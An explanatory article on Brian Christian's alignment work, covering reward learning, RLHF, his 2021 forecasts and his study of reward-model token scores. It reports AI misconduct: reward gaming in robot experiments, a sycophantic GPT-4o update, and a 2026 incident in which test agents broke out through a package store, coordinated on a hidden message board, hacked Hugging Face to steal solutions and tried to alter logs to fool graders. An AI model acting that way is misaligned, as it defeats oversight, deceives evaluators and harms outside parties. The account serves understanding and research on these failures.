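# Brian Christian's work on AI alignment, from The Alignment Problem to research on reward models

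## Christian's book and how machines learn goals from people

Brian Christian is an American writer and researcher whose subject is what computing reveals about people. He studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University and then wrote three non-fiction books. *The Most Human Human* (2011) is about conversation, and grew out of a 2009 contest in which judges typed to hidden partners and guessed which were programs. Christian was one of the human partners. *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), written with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, is about everyday decisions. *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is about values. Its title is the research field's name for a problem that Christian summed up for the University of Oxford as how to get machines to behave in accordance with human norms and values.

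Christian has held several posts at the University of California, Berkeley, which short biographies tend to combine by calling him a visiting scholar there. The *Research* page of his website lists them separately. He was a visiting scholar at the Institute of Cognitive and Brain Sciences (2012–2015), at the technology research centre CITRIS (2018–2019) and at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing (2020). At the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, the alignment group around the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he has been an affiliate since 2020 and a research fellow since 2026. This last connection is relevant to the book because Christian had been discussing alignment with Russell since 2014, and two of the ideas explained below come from Russell and his Berkeley colleagues.

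### One problem or two

When Christian began full-time work on the book in 2016, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had already warned one audience of existential danger from future AI, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* had warned another of harm from algorithms already in use. Christian suspected that researchers working on these two concerns were engaged in "the same project", as he put it in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021). A six-variable formula that recommends parole and a language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers both raise the question of how to get a learning system to do what people want. About half the researchers he discussed this idea with agreed. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, was an early supporter and thought the two problems were closely related even at a technical level.

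Two of Christian's cases show why the idea is attractive. In the first, which a 2020 Alignment Forum review of *The Alignment Problem* quotes at length, a program learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma are at low risk and can go home. Asthmatics did die less often, but this was because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the program would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. In the second, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road. As Christian understood the accident, the training data held no jaywalkers, and the software kept switching between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", recomputing her path each time. He compared this with image recognition that fails on women of colour, because in both cases part of the world is missing from the data.

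The comparison holds for failures of that type. It applies to far more capable systems only if those systems develop from present machine learning. Christian believed they would, but some safety researchers did not.

The book's structure follows from its argument. The first part, "Prophecy", has chapters on representation, fairness and transparency, which are all problems in systems already in use. "Agency" turns to reinforcement learning and its roots in psychology, and "Normativity" covers imitation, inference and uncertainty as ways of getting human wishes into a machine. Christian put the familiar cases first so that a reader who accepts that a badly trained program can keep someone in jail will find the later worries less strange. He told stories instead of openly debating sceptics. By his own count, reported in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*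 (Polhemus, 2020), he drew on four years of research and about one hundred interviews. He dropped a tenth chapter, on what to do when many people want different things, for lack of time and space.

Christian delivered the manuscript in October 2019. By March 2020 it had been typeset, and he could only replace a passage with one that fit the same space. The language models in the book are therefore word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Transformers, the network design behind GPT-3 and the chatbots that followed, are largely absent. Christian said in 2021 that he would give them more room if he rewrote the book. The chapters on inferring what people want have dated less, because they lead up to a method that developers later applied to transformers.

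### Rewards, and how to infer them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from points. A designer writes a reward, a rule that assigns points to what happens, and the program tries actions and gradually settles on a policy, a way of acting that collects as many points as it can. Writing the rule is often the hard part. Christian's favourite illustration is a group of Danish researchers in the 1990s who wanted a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. Points for arrival alone would have taught it nothing, because it would never have arrived by chance, so they added points for progress towards the goal. After a long weekend, they found the program riding in tight circles. Half of each circle led towards the goal and earned points, and the other half lost none. This is a misspecified objective, a stated goal that leaves out part of what its designers wanted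 and gives a bad result when pursued hard. Taking points away for moving away from the goal can fix this case, but Christian likened the general task to a game of whack-a-mole.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, distance from pedestrians and a preference for the middle lane, among other things. Both were competent drivers, but they did not think they could write down the right weight for each factor, whereas showing someone how to drive is much easier. Their method looks for weights under which the human driver outscores every policy the program has found so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the human's lead is very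 small.

Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, explains any behaviour at all. Abbeel and Ng could prove that their program would learn to drive about as well as the human by the human's own unknown standard, but not that it had found that standard. Good behaviour in familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence that a machine has learned the right goal.

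Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the same suspicion to goals that a designer does write down. Their robot has a stated reward: reach the target quickly, prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tested it on ground with only grass and dirt, and then the robot meets lava. Taken literally, the reward contains no objection to lava, so the robot drives in. Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and reads it in the light of the conditions the designer had in mind. The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write down a given reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by the designer's true standard, in the training conditions:

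P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β stands for how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Since the training environment had no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it predict the stated reward equally well. The robot cannot tell which is right, and if it also plans to avoid bad surprises, it goes around the lava. In simulation, this worked even when the designer had not built a lava detector. The drawback is that the same reasoning would also send the robot around a harmless new kind of paving.

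### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

A machine can't learn a task from demonstrations if nobody can demonstrate it. Few people can do a backflip, and fewer could steer a robot through one joint by joint, but most people can recognise one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a method that uses people's ability to recognise behaviour they can't demonstrate. They used it to train Hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator, to do a backflip.

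1. Hopper begins with random movements, from which the system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches a pair and chooses the clip that looks more like a backflip, or marks a tie, or declines to compare.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts its scores until they fit the choices collected so far.
4. Hopper trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn high predicted scores, and its new movements supply the next clips.

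These steps all run at the same time, so the predictor and the robot improve together. To save the person's time, the system trains several predictors side by side and presents the pairs on which they differ most.

After 900 human choices, which took less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he found the result very encouraging because people had passed on an almost aesthetic wish without demonstrating or defining it. That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI staff did define a backflip in a formula based on backward rotation, height and speed, though this took them two hours and produced a less elegant flip than the human choices did. The researchers also made the 900 choices themselves. Other tasks in the same paper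 are better evidence that outsiders can do the teaching, because contractors made the choices after reading a description of a sentence or two. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. In the video game Qbert, the program trained on human feedback did not get past the first level.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes two ways this training failed. In the game Pong, when the human choices stopped early, the program went on to situations that no person had judged. The predictor overrated some of them, which led to endless rallies in which neither side won a point. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. A learned reward can thus go wrong because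 the judgements run out or because the judges are mistaken, and more optimisation does not fix either problem.

### From choices to scores

The step from "this clip rather than that one" to a number rests on a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each option a score r. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

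With equal scores, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%; a gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.135), about 88%; a gap of 3 gives 95%. The difference between two chess players' ratings likewise estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the network's scores to make those choices as probable as possible under the rule. Suppose the network scores clip A one point above clip B. If the person picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and the scores barely change. If the person picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten is random. With a gap of 2 points, the predicted chance that the person picks the higher-scored clip is then 84% instead of 88%, and it never exceeds 95%, however wide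 the gap.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so a score of 5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of the alternatives. A high score means that an option is likely to be chosen over the others on offer, not that it is good. Christiano and colleagues accepted this because they found that people compare options far more consistently than they grade them.

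### The same recipe for language

A good answer, like a backflip, is easier to recognise than to define. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models therefore uses the same method with text instead of clips. People read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry rule, so that it gives any prompt and response a single score. If one explanation of a tax form scores 3.1 and another 1.1, the model predicts that people would prefer the first in 88% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write responses that score highly.

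In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) traced how learning from human feedback moved from robots to text. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues had people choose among four continuations of a passage. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries and had people choose between two at a time. By 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues were training models to answer questions of all kinds, shortly before commercial chatbots adopted the method.

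The people judging Hopper kept answering while it learned. In the sequence that Lambert and colleagues describe, developers instead finish the reward model before they optimise the language model against it. Training against a finished reward model brings back the danger seen in Pong, and researchers have found that language models trained this way for too long drift without getting better. Developers also now build the reward model from a base model that has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, rather than starting from nothing.

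The choices now also come from many people. If 73% of raters prefer one response to another, the rule records a gap of 1 between their scores, whether every rater mildly prefers the first or the raters split into two groups of unequal size, each certain of its choice. The scores don't show this conflict, which Christian's unwritten tenth chapter would have covered. Lambert and colleagues objected that hardly anyone could check what else went into the scores, because developers had rarely published their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although companies and outsiders tested the finished language models heavily.

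## What Christian expected in 2021 and what happened

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in pressing global problems, published Wiblin and Harris's long interview with Christian in March 2021. In the last third, Rob Wiblin asked him for personal guesses, including those too tentative for *The Alignment Problem*. The interview came out nine months after GPT-3 and more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. Christian gave no probabilities and hardly any dates, so the direction of his expectations is easier to check than their timing.

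### From backflips to chatbots

Christian was most confident about reward learning. He called methods that infer a goal from what people do or choose "one of the major thrusts of AI safety research", and noted that Jan Leike, who had just moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, had made reward modelling central to his approach. He was much less sure that these methods would scale. The most advanced work at the time was on summarising text. As an example of a social goal, he imagined showing people two simulated newspaper front pages from 2030 and asking which world was happier. He said that this was "not so simple".

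The step to language took about a year. In early 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF on people's instructions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT in about 85% of comparisons, a gap of 1.7 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in nearly the same way, and RLHF became a standard part of building a chatbot.

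It also failed at scale, in a way Christian had partly anticipated. He told Wiblin about someone with an alcohol addiction whose social media app had detected that they stared at pictures of alcohol. He feared a period in which companies could "optimise really well for this impoverished model of what people want". In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

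Developers have since moved much of their reinforcement learning to tasks that need no human judge. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that nobody can run RLHF for very long, because the language model learns to game the reward model (quoted in Willison 2024). A real reward, like winning a game, would not have this weakness, he said, but it is hard to define winning when the task is to summarise an article or tell a joke. Developers got round this difficulty with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model solves a mathematics problem or writes some code, and a program checks the answer or runs the code. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) owed much of their skill at reasoning to this kind of training. A model gains nothing by flattering a checking program, but it can sometimes pass the check by cheating.

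Christian's expectation about reward learning proved correct. His doubt did too, since nobody has taught a machine what a flourishing society is by asking people to compare pairs of societies, a hope he called "a little bit dreamy".

He also thought that text prediction, with a little fine-tuning afterwards, would run its course. "I think it will. Yes," he said when asked. He argued that people talk to achieve something. A speaker keeps a rough model of what the listener understands, picks words to change that understanding, and corrects the model from the replies. Christian saw no clear way for a system to learn this by filling in blanks in existing text. He guessed that general AI would come from combining a language model with something like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own simulation of a game and uses it to plan, though he left open whether planning might simply emerge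 in a huge transformer.

This has partly happened. Developers added a large second stage of training built around goals, and today's AI agents depend on it. But pretraining still comes first, and models plan mostly by writing text before they answer, without a separate simulator. The goals also differ from the ones Christian had in mind, since a model can pass a set of software tests without modeling what a listener understands.

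### Familiar methods, uncertain speed

Wiblin asked about three views that he associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley: that AI's abilities may increase very suddenly, that nobody can make current approaches safe as they become more powerful, and that superhuman AI would change the world very quickly. "I don't share any of those views", Christian replied. He expected a "slow takeoff" and thought future systems would be continuous with existing machine learning. He also thought researchers were more or less able to align the systems they had. Even so, he wanted MIRI, which had 20 to 30 staff, to get more resources. He said he would rest easier if several hundred people were working on its concerns.

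Christian was right about method. The leading models of 2026 are still neural networks that developers train first by prediction and then by reinforcement learning, and a researcher from 2021 would recognise most of the parts.

Speed is harder to judge, because familiar methods can still produce sudden gains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built an index of how well models can break into realistic computer systems. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend, but a jump in one field does not amount to a sudden takeoff in general. Christian never defined "slow", so this half of the forecast is too vague to judge.

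The closest Christian came to a numerical forecast was an extrapolation from the growth of models. GPT-3 had about 0.1% as many connections as a human brain, and at the rate models were growing, they would match the brain by 2022 or 2023, with roughly 175 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers). OpenAI kept the size of GPT-4 (2023) secret, but no developer announced a chatbot anywhere near that size in those years. The forecast of size was probably wrong, although models still became far more capable.

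### Bullshit, deception and the Hugging Face break-in

When Wiblin raised the possibility of an AI that hides its abilities, Christian said he was more worried, for now, about "bullshit". A liar knows the truth, has an idea of what the listener believes, and tries to make that belief wrong, whereas a bullshitter says whatever works. Christian mentioned a robot that had to move an object to a certain point but put it where it only looked right from the camera's angle. He did not count this as deception, because the training examples had not distinguished between being in the right place and looking that way to the camera. He thought deception was "waiting for us at the end of that road", but that a "long slog" through ordinary misalignment would probably come first.

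The first years of chatbots fit this description well. ChatGPT invented court cases and academic references, and GPT-4o, after an update that OpenAI later withdrew, told people what they wanted to hear. Neither fault requires an intent to deceive. The events of 2026 are harder to describe this way.

That July, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model for internal research could hack. The test, ExploitGym, came from researchers at UC Berkeley and three other institutions. It measures whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that usually block such work. The models had no direct internet access, only access to a store of software packages. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had got out through this store and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and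 datasets, to steal the test's solutions.

The trouble had started in May, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. An agent, a model that works on its own with software tools, was being trained on a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to break through the package store, failed, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. An alert on June 27 led staff to the board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI took the store offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had started a new board, writing their messages as folder names. Agents got into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI noticed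 suspicious activity on July 19.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the AI evaluation group METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, also describes a hack that agents coordinated on the board over several days. Leech and Fraser (2026) report in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* that, of tens of thousands of agents running in July, 1,196 found the board and more than 700 used it to discuss cheating.

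Stealing answers is cheating, which a bullshitter might also do, but some agents then came closer to lying as Christian defines it. They tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs so that the grader would believe they had solved the task honestly. They stated this purpose in their chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that none of the log tampering it observed had changed the records its graders and monitors read. It also found little evidence that agents had tried to fool human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

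Leech and Fraser call this tampering lying, but others distrust such words. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to the language of a viral summary that described the agents as secret "civilizations". Seth's caution is reasonable, but Christian's distinction does not depend on whether the agents have experiences. It is enough that their written reasoning included a plan to create a particular false belief.

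Christian therefore had the order right. People could disagree about whether five years is a "long slog", but his relaxed tone in 2021 suggested he expected it to take longer.

### The pass/fail score

In the title of his article on the break-in, Christian blames the test's "binary performance metric", a cause he considers unexamined. Such a metric gives a solved task a score of 1 and anything else a score of 0.

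This could matter on ExploitGym, where OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The test's creators think that some tasks may be impossible. On an impossible task, an honest report of failure scores 0, the same as a careless answer. If breaking into a server gives a 5% chance of finding the solution, the expected score rises to 0.05. If an honest report of failure scored 0.2 instead, cheating would improve the expected score only if it had more than a 20% chance of success. But a model trained on this score would also learn to give up on any solvable task where it rated its chances below 20%.

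The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This may be partly because agents work longer on hard tasks, since OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among its explanations, which is close to Christian's point.

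The test's metric cannot be the whole cause, because training changes a model and taking a test does not. OpenAI found that one agent in training, which had to recreate a hidden piece of software, worked out how to copy the original and received the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface did not allow, so it took control of its machine, changed the time that way, and was also rewarded. Cheating and this kind of probing both became more common as training went on. Willison (2026) suspects that the key to the incident is that it began while OpenAI was training a new model with verifiable rewards. If that is right, a pass/fail score does more damage in training than in a test like ExploitGym.

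Some commentators put the blame elsewhere. Fortune (2026) stressed that OpenAI had removed the safeguards on purpose and that the models were pursuing a goal it had given them. The computer scientist Cal Newport saw sloppy testing of systems whose job was to hack, not a rogue agent. OpenAI's later experiments partly support this view. Adding the instructions and software that surround its coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. But the agents also tried to break through the limits of their environment in the spreadsheet and social media post tasks, which had nothing to do with hacking.

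### Watching models and limiting access

In 2021 Christian was encouraged by research on how neural networks represent what they have learned. But its tools worked best on the image-recognition networks of the previous decade, and there were no comparable tools for transformers, so he put transparency "maybe five-ish years behind" capability. Researchers have since built such tools. In 2024, for example, a team at Anthropic identified millions of internal patterns in a Claude model, many linked to a recognisable idea such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening some of them.

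Yet OpenAI reconstructed the break-in mainly by reviewing what its models had written and done, including their chains of thought, across millions of runs. Christian did not foresee this written record, which is easier to read than the inside of a network but useful only if somebody reads it in time. Leech and Fraser point out that OpenAI failed for two months to deal with activity on its own machines that was recorded in something close to plain English. The gap Christian described was real in 2021 and has not closed, but nobody has a measure that would show whether it is still five years.

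The sixth expectation was about misuse. OpenAI could cut off anyone it caught using GPT-3 maliciously, because the model ran on the company's computers and customers reached it through an interface. Christian added that things would be different if someone matched GPT-3 on a MacBook Air with $100 of electricity. That has largely happened. In November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop, and such small models do far more than GPT-3 could. Local models also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used open models of its own to investigate the attack.

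Christian's forecast held, but it did not cover a danger on the company's side of the interface. No customer took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so there was no customer account to close. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

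The last of the seven was the most tentative. Christian "wouldn't be surprised" if future models treated even an explicit goal only as evidence of what people want, as in inverse reward design, and asked questions when a situation was unclear. The result is mixed. Chatbots do ask what a user means, and OpenAI's coding product has a mode in which a second model, separate from the one doing the work, reviews risky actions and either blocks them or asks the user to confirm. The agents in the July tests did not check with anyone. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer based on METR's data, at least twenty agents wrote about whether they should take part in the attack or other cheating, and three wrote about whether to warn a human. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn anyone.

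### Whether companies would keep paying

Christian was "more hopeful than not", though he found it hard to separate the evidence from his own optimistic temperament. One reason for hope was the growth of the field. In 2016, researchers who mentioned safety at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, got puzzled looks, and a year later the conference had a full-day workshop on it. He was also encouraged that experiments such as the backflip had succeeded when their designers did not count on it. Many safety researchers had recently changed jobs, and his main doubt was whether safety would remain a priority once companies concentrated on profitable products. He called this concern more hypothetical than based on the previous five years.

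Christian's doubt has proved justified, though its darkest version has not come true. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* report on two OpenAI employees who told executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and added no security measures. But OpenAI has also made sacrifices for safety. After the break-in it tightened its controls, which slowed its research. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September the company scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

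In the interview, Christian described climate change as an alignment problem because societies maximise profit or GDP, and whatever the measure leaves out gets worse. Wiblin objected that people have long known the measure is wrong, and that the harm continues because some groups benefit from it and the rest cannot coordinate to stop them. Christian called this "totally fair" and expected similar races to shape advanced AI. The warning at OpenAI fits Wiblin's account better than Christian's, since the two employees had already identified the problem and the obstacle was the release schedule.

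## What ten reward models prefer when every word is scored

In 2021 Christian saw two large gaps in what researchers knew about human preferences. The first was how to model the difference between what people do and what they want. If a driver reaching for a drink knocks the button that switches off the autopilot, the car should probably keep steering. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that a program that treats every action as deliberate will eventually see people contradict themselves, and may conclude that their preferences are "gibberish". People also plan around their own weaknesses. Someone who can't resist a drink in the fridge can still pour out all the alcohol in the house. Christian knew of no good formal model of this, and described what was missing as "all of cognitive science".

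The second gap, the subject of Christian's unwritten tenth chapter, was how to combine the preferences of people who want different things. He mentioned the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of merging rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. For example, one person may rank three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of reward model scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley–Terry rule gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split between any two of them, although two-thirds of the people prefer one to the other.

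According to Wood's *Brian Christian* (2024), *The Alignment Problem* had left Christian with a sense of "unfinished business". In 2022 he met Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had also worked at Google DeepMind, and in 2023 he began a doctorate in Summerfield's laboratory. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, contributed £29,700. Christian completed his thesis, *What Humans Want: Models of Preference, Choice, and Reward in Minds and Machines*, in 2026.

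Christian started from the gap between what people do and what they want. He told Wood that computer scientists had in effect written a giant IOU that read "insert actual model of human decision making here", almost the same phrase he had used in 2021. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that things have a fixed reward and that people act to get it. Christian's counterexample was Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and changes their value to him by deciding that they were sour anyway. Christian planned simulations and experiments with people to study how they revise the value of a goal, and of its alternatives, after choosing it.

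The question of whose preferences count led more directly to reward models. In The {Closed} Session's *AI Alignment with Brian Christian of 'The Alignment Problem'* (July 2023), Christian described the reward model as "a formal model of what people want". When a host objected that developers were aligning the chatbot to a focus group, he agreed. As he remembered it, the raters in OpenAI's early work were mostly men aged 25 to 34 from Bangladesh and the Philippines. In *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, Hamilton (2024) quotes him as surprised by how well RLHF had worked, but still asking "Whose values are the ones being aligned to?"

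A reward model addresses neither problem. It treats each choice as a sign of what the rater wants and combines all the raters' choices into one score.

### A quarter of a million answers

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examines these scores directly instead of the chatbots that developers train on them. ("Pessimal" means worst possible.) Christian wrote it with Hannah Rose Kirk, Jessica Thompson, Tsvetomira Dumbalska and Summerfield for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

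In 2024 a public leaderboard called RewardBench encouraged academics and independent developers to release their reward models. The researchers took nine models from its top twenty in January 2025 and added the best one with 2 billion parameters; the largest of the ten had 27 billion. Four used Google's Gemma as their base model and six used Meta's Llama. No major AI laboratory had released a reward model by then, so the results may not apply to the private ones behind ChatGPT or Claude.

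The researchers gave each model one question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, then sorted the tokens by score. This exhaustive token search took about 128,000 scores for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model. The tokens include words in many languages, pieces of words, emoji and scraps of computer code. Testing them all means nobody has to guess in advance which words will be interesting. The search is limited to one-token answers because all two-token answers for Gemma would require more than 65 billion scores.

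Christian and his colleagues also tried the more usual approach of ranking words by how likely a language model is to produce them next. Those lists were messier, with words such as "The" and "A" near the top. Gemma models that had not gone through post-training also ranked "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" highly, which were missing from the top of the reward models' lists.

The reward models differed widely, even when they came from the same developer. One developer's small Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" first, followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). The same developer's Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and also placed "opportunity" and "discovery" high. The lowest-ranked items were slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based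 one. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers shaped the Gemma-based model's list more, while training against unhelpful answers shaped the Llama-based model's list more.

Some of the differences have little to do with values. The Llama-based model scored "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that gap implies that people would prefer the capitalized version in 72% of comparisons, which is hard to believe. Raters normally compare whole responses, so scoring single words takes a reward model far from anything people have judged, as happened in Pong. The scores for one-word answers therefore reflect a model's erratic scoring of unfamiliar input as well as its values.

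The disagreement between models followed a pattern, however. Models close together on the leaderboard tended to produce similar rankings, and sharing a base model made their rankings slightly more similar still. Christian followed up on the base-model finding in his next study.

### Good words, bad words and common words

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. To see what the high-scoring tokens had in common, the researchers used lists of words that experts had rated by emotional tone. More positive words scored higher, as one would expect for "the greatest thing ever". But in eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones, so these models distinguished good answers from very good ones more finely than bad answers from very bad ones.

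When the researchers asked for "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed on average, and the scores became more sensitive to differences among negative words. Only five of the ten models showed this reversal.

Developers ask raters which response is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues warn that this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, even though safety depends on telling those responses apart. They cite an experiment in which people compared two holiday trips. People asked which trip they preferred tended to pick the one with more attractions, but people asked to cancel one tended to cancel that same trip, because it also had more drawbacks.

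The worry is plausible, but the study does not test it, because the researchers changed the question that the models scored and not the one that raters had answered during training. A more innocent explanation is that "traffic" and "murder" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so there is little reason for a good reward model to separate them.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which Christian and his colleagues compare to people's habit of liking what they have seen often. Because positive words are common in English, the researchers allowed for tone. The effect remained in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". That is half of the thirty cases, which suggests that something other than human judgement is affecting the scores. The researchers suspect that the effect comes from pretraining, where a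 model learns how often each word occurs, but raters may also simply prefer familiar words.

### Comparing the models with people

The reward models differ, so they cannot all be right, but comparing them with each other does not show how far each is from human opinion. To measure that, the researchers used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors a pair of things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and asks "Which do you rank higher?" The site turns the choices into ratings like those of chess players. By January 2025, 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices among 7,530 items. The researchers had the reward models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

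They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average tau between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, meaning they ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual models ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. The average between two reward models was 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of pairs.

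The human figure is hard to interpret. The users are volunteers who may not resemble the wider public, they saw pictures that the models did not, and "rank higher" could mean "more important" as easily as "greater". The researchers had no data on individual users, so they could not check how well two groups of people would agree. If that agreement were low, 0.29 would look much better.

These objections do not apply to comparisons between the models, because they all scored the same items as answers to the same question. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines. A developer who replaces one highly ranked reward model with another therefore also changes the values the chatbot learns, probably without knowing how.

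"Universe" came first in the human ranking, but its average rank among the models was 320th. "Gravity" and "Breathing" fell by similar amounts, and "Electronics" fell from 78th to 3,966th. The models' top-ranked words were mostly feelings and ideals, such as "Hope" and "Happiness". Christian and colleagues wonder whether a system that learns only from text misses the value of things that people know through their bodies. The question's wording may be a simpler explanation, since many people would name an ideal when asked for the "greatest" thing.

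### Words for groups of people

The most troubling difference was in the ranking of "Black people", which users placed about 200th and the models placed 6,591st on average, in the bottom eighth of the list. Terms for minorities also scored low in the exhaustive search. "Homosexuals", for example, was the second-lowest token in the Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first.

Christian and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When developers train a reward model to mark down harmful text, the rejected examples contain many hateful remarks about minorities, so the model may learn to mark down the group's name as well as the hatred. Hate-speech detectors have similarly flagged harmless sentences because they contained "Muslim" or "mosque". The same process may explain why "human sexual activity" ranked 45th among users but 5,913th among the models.

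The scores for "the worst thing ever" support this explanation. Names of groups often scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions. If a model had learned that a group is bad, the group's name should score well as an answer to "worst". In the small Gemma-based model, "Jews" had the lowest combined score on the two questions of all the tokens that Gemma and Llama share. "Africans" and "Asians" were close by, as were "Germans" and "Whites". This looks more like a general avoidance of naming groups than a ranking of them.

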